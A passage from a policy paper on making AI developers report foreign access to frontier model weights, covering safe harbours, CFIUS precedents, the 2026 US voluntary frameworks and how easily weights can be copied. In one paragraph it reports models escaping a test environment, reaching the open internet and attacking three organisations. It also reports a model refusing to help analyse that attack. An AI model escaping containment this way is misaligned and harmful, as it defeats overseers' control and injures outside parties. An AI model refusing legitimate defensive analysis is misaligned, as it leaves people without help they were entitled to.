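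The German manufacturer Bosch received the security division's first declination under the new policy. From 2020 to 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required US licences. BIS alleged 109 violations and said that Bosch staff had overlooked warnings from other companies. Bosch reported the sales to the division before finishing its own investigation, and added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. Bosch still had to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counted towards a BIS penalty of about $36 million (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). BIS had halved the penalty because Bosch disclosed the sales and cooperated.

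Bosch's experience shows that leniency can be valuable and still leave a company owing a large sum. Leniency also depends on which agencies a company tells. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that a company that discloses only to BIS generally earns no credit from the Justice Department, although prosecutors may make an exception for a disclosure in good faith. A foreign-access law could avoid this problem by making one filing count with every agency.

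### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies give the government and each other technical evidence of a cyber threat, such as an internet address that hackers are using, and offers immunity and confidentiality when they do. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing this evidence in line with the Act. Companies also get an exemption from public-records requests and keep their legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

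Sharing is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act lets an agency demand information or make a federal contract depend on sharing it. The Act as passed by Congress does let regulators use what companies share to inform cybersecurity rules.

The Act protects a company from liability for sharing evidence of an attack, but not from lawsuits over the attack itself. If hackers stole Tarn's weights, Tarn could safely tell the government which addresses they had used, but its customers could still sue over poor security. The Act also wouldn't cover most of a foreign-access declaration, because an ownership chart or a list of technicians is not technical evidence of a threat.

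The best published results concern Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service that exchanges evidence of cyber threats between computers. In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the DHS Office of Inspector General found that the number of items shared rose from about one million in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024. But one private company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, although the legal protections did not change. The inspectors blamed inadequate outreach. Legal protection was not enough to keep companies in this service, though they may have continued to share through other channels the Act protects.

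The Act's protections may soon lapse again. They first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since relied on short renewals, with occasional lapses. The February 2026 renewal was retroactive, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so companies that had shared information during a lapse learned only afterwards that the law protected them. A stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff of more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing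 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

### Four tests

Suppose the government clears Tarn's data centre. A broad safe harbour would protect the whole arrangement, including from private lawsuits, for as long as it lasts, and would forgive any breach that Tarn discloses. A narrow one would cover only the model, owners and powers listed in the declaration, and only until a stated date. It would forgive a disclosed breach only if officials didn't already know about it.

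| What happens next | Broad safe harbour | Narrow safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The model proves far more capable than anyone thought | Tarn keeps it at the site, and officials can only ask for changes | Officials can add conditions or order its removal, but cannot punish Tarn for having kept it there |
| The state fund sells its 40% of the landlord | The clearance continues under the new owner | The clearance lapses unless Tarn reports the sale and files again |
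| Thieves copy the weights | Tarn faces no penalty and no lawsuits | Tarn faces no penalty for using the site, but may face one for neglecting agreed security, and victims can sue |
| Tarn discloses a breach that officials are already investigating | Tarn receives full leniency | Tarn receives no credit for disclosure, but may receive some for cooperation |

The narrow version works better for a more capable model, but officials could abuse it. If they could reopen a clearance over any newly found weakness, even one as disputed as the flaw behind the June 2026 directive, Tarn could not rely on that clearance in its planning. To limit such abuse, the law could require a senior official to explain in writing what the model can do that officials did not know about when they cleared it.

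Replacement models are a more routine problem. A developer that installs six new models a year replaces each one after about two months, and a 30-day review would take up half of that time. Officials could instead set a capability level in advance and clear future models up to that level.

When the landlord is sold, the deadline for reporting the sale should run from when Tarn learned of it, or reasonably should have. But the new owner might be able to send its own technicians to the machines on the first day, so officials would need the power to make Tarn withdraw the weights while they review the buyer, even if Tarn has done nothing wrong.

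CFIUS has dealt with something close to the theft case. The phone company T-Mobile agreed to security terms with the committee in 2018, and in 2024 CFIUS fined it $60 million for failing to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to sensitive data and for failing to report some incidents promptly. In another case, a party failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property, and officials sent a letter recording the violation instead of imposing a fine. The Treasury Department says such letters have generally gone to first-time offenders whose inadvertent violations did no harm to national security. A theft of frontier weights would probably not qualify for a letter, even if the original filing was honest.

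Immunity from private lawsuits is hardest to justify after a theft. Victims of an attack using the stolen model would have had no part in the bargain between Tarn and the government, and might not know about it because the filing was confidential. Developers may not need this protection to support regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, though it leaves the legal standard undefined.

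Existing export practice is close to the narrow version once an investigation has begun. To get full credit, a company has to approach BIS before the agency opens its own investigation, as Long explains. This discourages companies from waiting until they are about to be caught. But investigations are often secret, and Tarn might report a breach the day after finding it, then learn that an employee had tipped off BIS a week earlier. A fairer rule would also give full credit to a developer that reported within a few days of discovery and did not know about the investigation. Officials would have to rely partly on the developer's internal records to establish both facts.

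### Paperwork and tied hands

A safe harbour can reward a developer for thorough reporting even if its security is not good. Suppose one developer files a full account of a site with mediocre security, while a competitor runs a better-protected site and files nothing. If officials clear the first site, only its developer is protected from later action. The government also gives up some freedom to correct its mistakes, since a CFIUS-style safe harbour has no exception for a bad decision. This is a bigger problem in AI than in most industries, because officials may learn much more about a model in the year after clearance.

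Supporters can reply that three limits keep the government's commitment small. Clearances expire, so officials must review the access again. Filers must report changes, and the protection covers only what they filed. CFIUS already has versions of the last two limits. Its regulations require parties to promptly report material changes to the information they filed, and a clearance covers only the transaction that officials reviewed. But CFIUS clearances do not expire. If clearances for foreign access lasted two years, a mistaken one would bind officials for two years at most.

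These limits work better for chips and leases than for weights. When a clearance expires, the government can order a developer to stop using a site, but it cannot recover a copy of the weights that someone made the year before. A duty to report changes also depends on the developer noticing them and reporting them honestly.

The limits also make the safe harbour less useful to developers. Tarn's lease lasts three years, so a two-year clearance would leave it paying in the third year for a site it might not be allowed to use. Unpredictable protection has also caused problems under the 2015 cyber law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that short renewals and lapses have made it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act or to make long-term plans for sharing. That problem arose because the law itself expired. Congress could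 avoid it here by keeping clearances valid for their full term even if the scheme ends.

The government could also promise never to punish Tarn for an arrangement that Tarn described accurately and ran as agreed, while keeping the power to impose new conditions after the clearance expires or if the risk changes. Officials would then have more freedom to correct a mistake, and Tarn would have no reason to fear that its declaration would be used as evidence against it. However, Tarn could still lose the use of an expensive site through no fault of its own. The paperwork problem would also remain unless officials inspected sites before clearing them.

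## Why a developer would file, and whether filing should be compulsory

A safe harbour attracts filings only if developers expect to lose something by staying silent. Tarn, the invented developer in the sample declaration, could compare two expected costs before deciding whether to declare its data centre abroad. It should file if

p × L > C + q × M

p is the chance that officials find and challenge the arrangement if Tarn does not report it, and L is what Tarn would lose if they did. C is the cost of filing, q is the chance that officials attach conditions, and M is the cost of meeting them. The left side is the expected cost of not filing, and the right side is the expected cost of filing.

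### Putting numbers on the decision

Tarn leases 4,096 chips for three years. At an invented rent of $2.80 per chip per hour, the lease costs about $300 million. Tarn could lose most of that if officials ordered it to leave soon after the lease began and the landlord held it to the contract. Suppose filing costs $2 million, conditions would cost $50 million, and the chance of conditions is 12%, the share of CFIUS notices that ended with them in 2025. The expected cost of filing is then $2 million plus 12% of $50 million, or $8 million. Tarn should file if the chance of a challenge is above 8/300, or about 2.7%.

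CFIUS filings give some idea of realistic costs. Floyd notes that the government charges at most $300,000 for a notice, but that legal fees can bring the total into the millions. He also cites a law firm's estimate that an agreement requiring an outside monitor or auditor can cost $1 million or more a year. Three years of monitoring would therefore be only a small part of Tarn's $50 million. The rest would be lost business, for example if officials allowed only an older model at the site.

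The value of p is much harder to estimate. CFIUS opens inquiries into only a few dozen of the thousands of unreported deals it identifies each year, so the average p for investments may well be below 2.7%. Tarn's p depends on how many people know about the arrangement. Dozens of engineers, technicians and executives would know about a leased data centre, but perhaps three people would know that a contractor has a password.

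Changing one or two of the invented figures at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Case | Expected cost of filing | Loss that filing would avoid | Filing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's site, as above | $8 million | $300 million | 2.7% |
| Filing costs nothing | $6 million | $300 million | 2.0% |
| Conditions cost half as much | $5 million | $300 million | 1.7% |
| Another agency could still order Tarn out, so clearance removes only half the risk | $8 million | $150 million | 5.3% |
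| A harmless site, with a 2% chance of conditions | $3 million | $300 million | 1.0% |
| A risky site, with a 60% chance of conditions | $32 million | $300 million | 10.7% |
| A copy of the weights that Tarn has already sold abroad | $8 million | $5 million | Never |

Cheaper conditions would help more than a shorter form, because conditions make up three quarters of the expected cost. More worryingly, if p is 5% for both sites, the developer with the harmless site files and the developer with the risky one does not. Officials would then receive reports mainly about arrangements that need no attention. They could correct this by searching hardest for the riskiest arrangements, but they would have to know roughly where to look.

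### When a developer has little to lose

In the last case in the table, Tarn sold a copy of its weights to a foreign company last year, when export rules did not require a licence. Officials now discover the sale and might be able to forbid Tarn from sending updates or giving technical help, but the buyer already has the weights. Tarn still has the money and its own copy. Since no rule required Tarn to report the sale, it faces no penalty for staying silent.

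Tarn would lose only legal fees and perhaps some later payments, which might come to $5 million. Filing would cost $8 million, so it would not be worthwhile even if discovery were certain (p would have to exceed 160%).

CFIUS has more influence over a share purchase, because a foreign investor who may have to sell at a bad price has a reason to seek clearance first. The government has similar influence over a lease, but that influence declines with time. After two years, Tarn has only about $100 million of rent left to lose, and the threshold for p rises from 2.7% to 8%. A developer that does not file at the start therefore has less reason to file with each year that passes.

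### Floyd's seller

Floyd, then a law student at American University, found a similar weakness in CFIUS. The committee can fine parties for material misstatements or omissions, for missing a compulsory filing, and for breaking conditions. None of these penalties applies to a US company that sells all its assets in a deal for which filing is voluntary. If officials later find a security risk, the foreign buyer has to give up the business, while the American seller keeps the money.

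This happened with Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals. Ralls bought four American wind-farm companies with land in and around restricted Navy airspace, and did not file first. The President ordered it to sell, but the government took no action against the sellers.

In Floyd's hypothetical deal, LogisticsWatch, which an Indonesian shipping conglomerate controls, pays $10 million for all of IntraCoastal Data, a US company that tracks commercial ships from satellite images and other open sources. IntraCoastal's data might incidentally capture activity at the naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. CFIUS can review the deal because a foreign buyer gains control, but the parties don't have to file. If officials discover the sale later, they can make LogisticsWatch resell the business, but IntraCoastal's former owners keep the $10 million. L is therefore zero for them, and filing isn't worthwhile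 however likely discovery is.

Floyd proposes two remedies. CFIUS would publish annual non-binding guidance with examples of deals that merit a voluntary filing. It could also claw back money from former owners who did not file, if it later found that it would have judged the deal a security risk. The fine could not exceed "$5,000,000 or the value of the transaction". Floyd doesn't specify which limit would apply, which matters in his own example, where a $5 million fine would leave the sellers with half the price.

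The clawback would also work only if owners who didn't file were likely enough to be caught. Suppose filing would cost IntraCoastal's owners $300,000 and they expect no conditions. They would do better to file if the chance of discovery is above 3% with a $10 million fine, or above 6% with a $5 million fine. If the chance is only 1% or 2%, they would do better to take the money without filing. The proposal also has a fairness problem, since sellers would pay for failing to predict what a secretive committee would have decided. Floyd's annual guidance would reduce that problem but not remove it.

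A further objection is that buyers can protect themselves. LogisticsWatch could refuse to complete the purchase without clearance, or demand a lower price to cover the risk, either of which would give the sellers a reason to file. Floyd would probably reply with the case of Grindr, a dating app whose Chinese owner, Kunlun Tech, had to resell it after CFIUS intervened. The parties had considered filing and decided against it, which he thinks was against the buyer's interest. This is only one case, but it shows that buyers don't always insist on clearance when they should.

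The argument is weaker for most frontier developers because they stay in business. Suppose officials discover that Tarn sold a copy of its weights and respond by examining its next 20 filings more closely, and each delay costs Tarn $10 million. Tarn's loss rises from $5 million to $205 million, and filing pays if p is above 3.9%. Closer review of later filings can thus penalize Tarn as a fine would, even though nobody can retrieve the copy. But this deters Tarn only if it expects officials to remember the sale, and officials might be lenient with a developer whose models they use themselves.

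Floyd's argument does apply to a developer that is about to disappear. A failing laboratory might sell its weights to a foreign company to pay its creditors, since it would have no future filings to worry about. A clawback could come too late, because the laboratory might have paid out the money and closed before officials learned of the sale. Officials would need to know about the sale before it happened.

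### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

The US government made two main attempts in 2026 to get voluntary cooperation from frontier developers, starting with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. It also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers could:

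- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners; and
- help officials choose the partners that get early access.

A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Under the final order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

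The White House presented the finished framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present national security risks. One source said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Officials would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log all access. The developer's own employees might have only limited use of the model during the review.

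Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Some of their developers worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to the President to ask for the framework to be published (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the free-market right, to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards and procedures.

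The other attempt was the White House accord of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed. Mascellino describes four layers: companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and that the text refers vaguely to possible future laws.

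The accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

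None of these arrangements is known to require or invite a report of foreign access.

| Arrangement | Closest it comes to foreign access | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and a role for officials in choosing early partners | Any mention of foreign landlords, investors, employees or customers |
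| The August framework | Logs of who uses a model during the government's review | Any reported provision on foreign access, though the text is secret |
| The September accord | An auditor might check who can open the weights | Any such duty among the four layers, or any report to the government |

A separate presidential memorandum of 5 June comes a little closer. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Officials could ask Tarn about its foreign landlord during this work, but the memorandum, as the research service describes it, offers no safe harbour for answering.

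### Cooperation, or licensing without law

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can argue that they are faster to set up. The White House had a framework to show companies 63 days after the President signed the order, while neither of the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposals appears to have become a final rule. Officials can also change their questions without a new rulemaking, which is useful when developers replace their models every few months. On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

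Cooperation may matter even more than speed in reporting foreign access, because officials cannot independently check most facts about the weights. A developer required by law to file can answer each question literally and volunteer nothing, while one that wants the government's help against hackers has a reason to mention, for example, that its engineers are worried about a new maintenance contractor.

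The Congressional Research Service agrees that taking part may bring developers closer collaboration on security. It also expects them to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, which would add to C. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so a single refusal would leave officials without reports from about a fifth of them.

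Critics reply that developers are not really free to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, bases its argument on the order of events. Ten days after promising no mandatory licensing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that this was bad news and that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

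Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also sees a "de facto licensing regime", and told Nolan that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The two critics disagree about how much AI regulation is desirable, which makes their agreement on this point more persuasive. Under the voluntary framework, a company has only a secret document and its relationship with the White House to rely on, whereas an applicant for a real licence usually has a statute, published criteria and a court to appeal to. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials secretly granting early access to a new model to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart.

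The evidence of coercion is circumstantial. OpenAI had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which is also its customer. The order against Anthropic came before the framework, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join, though officials said Anthropic had refused earlier requests. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to provide for that openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to override the decision.

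If the critics are right about the threat, Tarn might file even if the safe harbour is worth nothing, because it fears that silence would annoy officials who can suspend its best-selling model. The government would receive more declarations, but Tarn's lawyers would remove anything that the same officials might use against the company. A known penalty for concealing foreign access would also raise L, but Tarn could avoid it by telling the truth, which might not protect it from an unpredictable threat.

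### The case for a duty to report, and the case for leaving developers alone

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should vet frontier models before release, as it does cars and medicines. He points out that a developer can abandon a voluntary arrangement at any time, and that the June order followed a tip from another company rather than a systematic evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

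He acknowledges that agencies deciding which models reach the public can take years over products that change in months, and that a White House could abuse the power to block a release. Both risks would be smaller under a duty to report foreign access, because Tarn could disclose its landlord and carry on unless officials objected under some other law. The duty would also address the problem of the harmless and risky sites, since both developers would have to file. Careful companies would no longer take on a burden that their competitors could avoid by not filing.

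But a developer can break a reporting law, and the same inequality shows when it would have a financial reason to. If filing has an expected cost of $8 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to bring the developer's total loss if caught above $160 million before filing is the less expensive choice. Large companies obey many laws for other reasons, such as their executives' personal liability and their auditors' questions. Still, a legal duty with a small fine and no inspections would do little to make the developer that most wants to hide something file.

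The best argument for leaving developers alone is that they already have a strong reason to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. A thief who copies Tarn's model can compete with Tarn. A government register would also be a target for foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the sensitive model details that officials would collect under Executive Order 14409. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that rules officials write in private with the largest companies might favour those companies.

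This argument works well for theft but poorly for lawful deals. If Tarn sells a copy of its weights to a foreign company for $100 million and the buyer passes the model to a hostile government, other people bear most of the damage. Tarn's interest in guarding its weights does not stop it from selling them. Developers also cannot count on a government that lacks information not to intervene. In June 2026, an administration that opposed burdensome regulation barred every foreigner from two models.

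### What bills and state laws would compel

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, is the main federal proposal for compulsory oversight. Sexton explains that the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims and procedures. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk in a model would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even during its development.

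Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public. He also worries that auditors paid by the laboratories could end up approving their work without real scrutiny. The 72-hour report is poorly suited to foreign access because it is triggered by an imminent catastrophic risk in a model. An auditor who knew all about a 40% stake in Tarn's landlord would have no reason to make one. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

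States have moved faster. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Pillsbury noted in June that a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

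These laws mainly require reports after something has gone wrong. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Tarn's landlord has authorised access to the building, and nobody has been hurt, so Tarn would have no incident to report. Even a theft of the weights might not qualify until someone used the stolen copy to injure people. A 2024 federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had the government study voluntary reporting of AI incidents, but it lapsed.

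The state laws could still affect the filing decision. Whistleblower protections make it safer for Tarn's engineers to tell officials about a dangerous arrangement, which raises p. The penalties have a much smaller effect on L. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than the $2 million Tarn would spend preparing a foreign-access declaration. If a foreign-access law copied that figure, a developer that cared only about the fine would save money by breaking the law, even if it was certain to be caught.

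### Where to require a filing

A government could limit compulsory filing to cases where developers have little reason to volunteer. A developer would have to send a short report before giving a foreign party a readable copy of the weights or the keys to an encrypted one. The penalty for concealment would have to be large enough to deter it, perhaps a multiple of what the foreign party paid. Developers would rarely transfer their newest models this way, so the paperwork would be modest. A failing laboratory that wanted to sell its weights abroad would have to report the sale beforehand, while officials could still stop it if they had the legal power.

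Filing could stay voluntary for leased data centres. Tarn has $300 million at stake in its lease, so a reliable clearance would be worth paying for even if the chance of a challenge were only 3%. CFIUS similarly divides its caseload between voluntary and compulsory filings.

Tarn's own site would be hard to place in either group, because the landlord's technicians can touch chips that hold decrypted weights. Tarn would call this a lease of computing power, but a cautious official might say it gives a foreign company a readable copy of the model. The law could settle this by requiring a report wherever a model runs on machines that a foreign party can physically reach. That would cover most foreign data centres, leaving only encrypted backups, investors and a few unusual contracts to voluntary reporting.

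## Why copyable weights weaken controls made for physical assets

It makes sense to require a report before a developer hands over its weights only if a report afterwards would be much less useful. The argument for that view has four steps:

1. Officials who screen a deal rely on being able to count the asset, know where it is, and force its return or sale.
2. Someone can copy model weights without depriving the owner of them, and perhaps without leaving a trace.
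3. Nobody can reliably recall a copy.
4. A review that begins after the transfer therefore comes too late, and a forced sale does not restore the earlier position.

When the President ordered Ralls to sell its wind farms, officials knew where the land was and could check whether Ralls had left. CFIUS also screens deals involving assets that people can copy, such as customer data and technical designs. For those, it relies less on counting and recovery and largely on conditions that keep the foreign party away from the files, such as separate computer networks. These conditions work only if officials impose them before anyone makes a copy.

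### How long a copy takes

The earlier estimate of two terabytes for a model with one trillion parameters assumed two bytes per parameter. Developers often run models at a lower precision of one byte per parameter, which reduces the file to one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send that file at a steady speed. It also covers a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

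| Connection speed | One trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 259 days |

Even the slowest connection in the table could transfer a model's weights before a slow review ends. At one megabit per second, far slower than most home broadband, sending the smaller file would take about 90 days, the time CFIUS has for a full review and investigation. At about three megabits per second, the file would arrive within the 30 days the committee has to assess a declaration.

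Moving chips is much harder to hide than copying weights. The 4,096 chips at Tarn's site abroad would fill 512 eight-chip servers, which would weigh about 70 tonnes in total at roughly 140 kilograms each. A thief would need lorries to take them and several megawatts of electricity to run them somewhere else. Tarn would notice the theft at once because its customers would stop getting answers, whereas copying the weights would not interrupt its service.

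### Whether the owner would notice

A developer that monitors traffic leaving its servers has a fair chance of spotting the theft of a terabyte of weights, because the transfer is so large. Smaller thefts are possible too. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, stole more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. As plain text, those pages would take up about six megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the weights. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, more than two years after the thefts (Mahmood, 2026, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The conviction allowed the court to punish Ding, but it could not establish that no other copies existed.

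Events in July 2026 suggest that developers can be slow to notice problems on their own systems. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later reported that its models had reached the open internet and attacked three organisations. Both companies discovered the breaches only days or weeks afterwards, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and developers probably guard their weights more closely than their test environments. But if a developer took days to notice a theft of weights, a 13-minute transfer would already be complete.

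The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also found that security varies across the industry, with some developers committing to protect weights against criminal gangs and insiders and others making no public commitment. Relying on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Mahmood told Congress that laboratory insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. The Gladstone report is evidence of what those insiders suspect, not of any particular theft.

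These findings are compatible, because a successful spy would not announce a theft, and the developer might never discover it or might keep it quiet. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that thefts are rare, and it means nobody can say how often a reporting scheme would have helped.

Foreign states also seem to have more reason to steal models than before. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, argues that China had limited reasons to steal American models until recently, partly because Chinese companies aimed for cheap, widely used models instead of the most capable ones. He thinks this is changing as models become useful in cyberattacks. For example, a government that is not among Anthropic's selected partners cannot buy access to a Mythos model to test it. Chinese officials may still distrust a stolen model because they worry that foreign developers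 can plant hidden triggers in their products.

### Getting a copy back

Partial recovery is useful for chips but may be useless for weights. If officials recover 90% of Tarn's 4,096 chips, whoever took them has about 410 left and can do only a tenth as much computing. If officials find nine out of ten copies of the weights, whoever has the tenth still has the whole model. Even with a 90% chance of finding each of five copies, officials would have only a 59% chance of finding all five, and they would not know whether they had succeeded.

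The best objection is that many foreign holders obey the law. A Canadian bank with a copy of the weights has branches, executives and US customers, so it would probably delete the file if a court or a contract required it to. Officials could check its servers and threaten penalties for a false statement. A recall can therefore work well enough against a company that officials can punish, but it is much less likely to work against a foreign intelligence service or a company that expects its own government to protect it.

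Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government allowed foreigners to use Anthropic's models again 18 days after its June 2026 directive ended their access. The government could end and restore access because foreigners had been using the models on machines that Anthropic controlled. The directive would have had no effect on a copy of the weights already running on someone else's servers.

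Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that depend on American models to keep downloadable models as a hedge, because a foreign government can withdraw access to an online service. Downloaded copies are valuable to these countries because they are hard to recall, which is also why they worry the exporting government.

For the same reason, a forced sale does not undo a transfer of weights. Similarly, China's order over Manus could not guarantee that Meta kept no copies of the technology. If a foreign company bought part of Tarn and received its weights, an order to sell the shares would end the buyer's legal rights but would not by itself remove the weights from the buyer's servers.

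### What a copy is worth without the developer

These difficulties would matter less if a copied model were of little use to its new holder. Export controls could limit its use by restricting the chips that large models need, but the number of chips needed depends on the job. A server with eight Nvidia B200s has enough memory for the one-terabyte file. At a third of its rated speed, it could process about 3,000 tokens a second, or 260 million a day. A chat service with ten million users who each needed 10,000 tokens a day would require about 390 such servers, or 3,100 chips.

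Chip controls can therefore make it hard to run a large commercial service on stolen weights, but a small team could do a lot with one server. Training the model on that server would have taken more than 600 years, based on the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Weights also lose value as better models appear. Mahmood puts China's lag behind the American frontier at about seven months, and Lohn at about half a year. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That seems too high for a single theft if the lead is only seven months, though it might be right for know-how that helps a rival train every later model. A seven-month lead is still valuable. It is slightly longer than the six months a refiled CFIUS case can take, so weights copied at the start of such a review would lose most of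 that lead by the end.

Age reduces a model's commercial value more than its abilities. A model that could find flaws in hospital software on the day it was stolen can still find them seven months later, unless someone has fixed the software. Officials should therefore worry longer about a stolen model that is good at cyberattacks than about one that is good at writing advertisements.

A further objection is that a copy is worth less without the developer's staff, software and updates. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take engineers with decades of experience to keep running. He adds that companies are now writing down much of this know-how so that AI systems can use it, which makes it easier to steal. Mahmood argues that weights already differ from most trade secrets, because a thief can run or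 retrain a model immediately.

The response to the Hugging Face break-in supports Mahmood. When an American model refused to help analyse the attack, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines, according to Just Security. Hugging Face needed no staff from the model's developer, but the developer had prepared the model for outsiders to use. Stolen weights might come without the software that runs them, so a thief could need skilled engineers and time to get them working.

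Physical controls fail too. Lohn says that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. Officials evidently do not know where every chip is, so it would be wrong to compare perfect control of chips with no control of weights. But the damage grows more easily with weights, because a person with one copy can make another at almost no cost. A smuggler who wants to double a customer's computing power has to obtain twice as many chips, and every shipment gives officials another chance to catch someone.

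### Distillation and downloadable models

A foreign company can also gain some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training its own model on the original model's answers (distillation). According to Mahmood, Anthropic has reported more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax. The 16 million exchanges average only about 670 per account, so many of the accounts might have looked like those of busy, legitimate customers.

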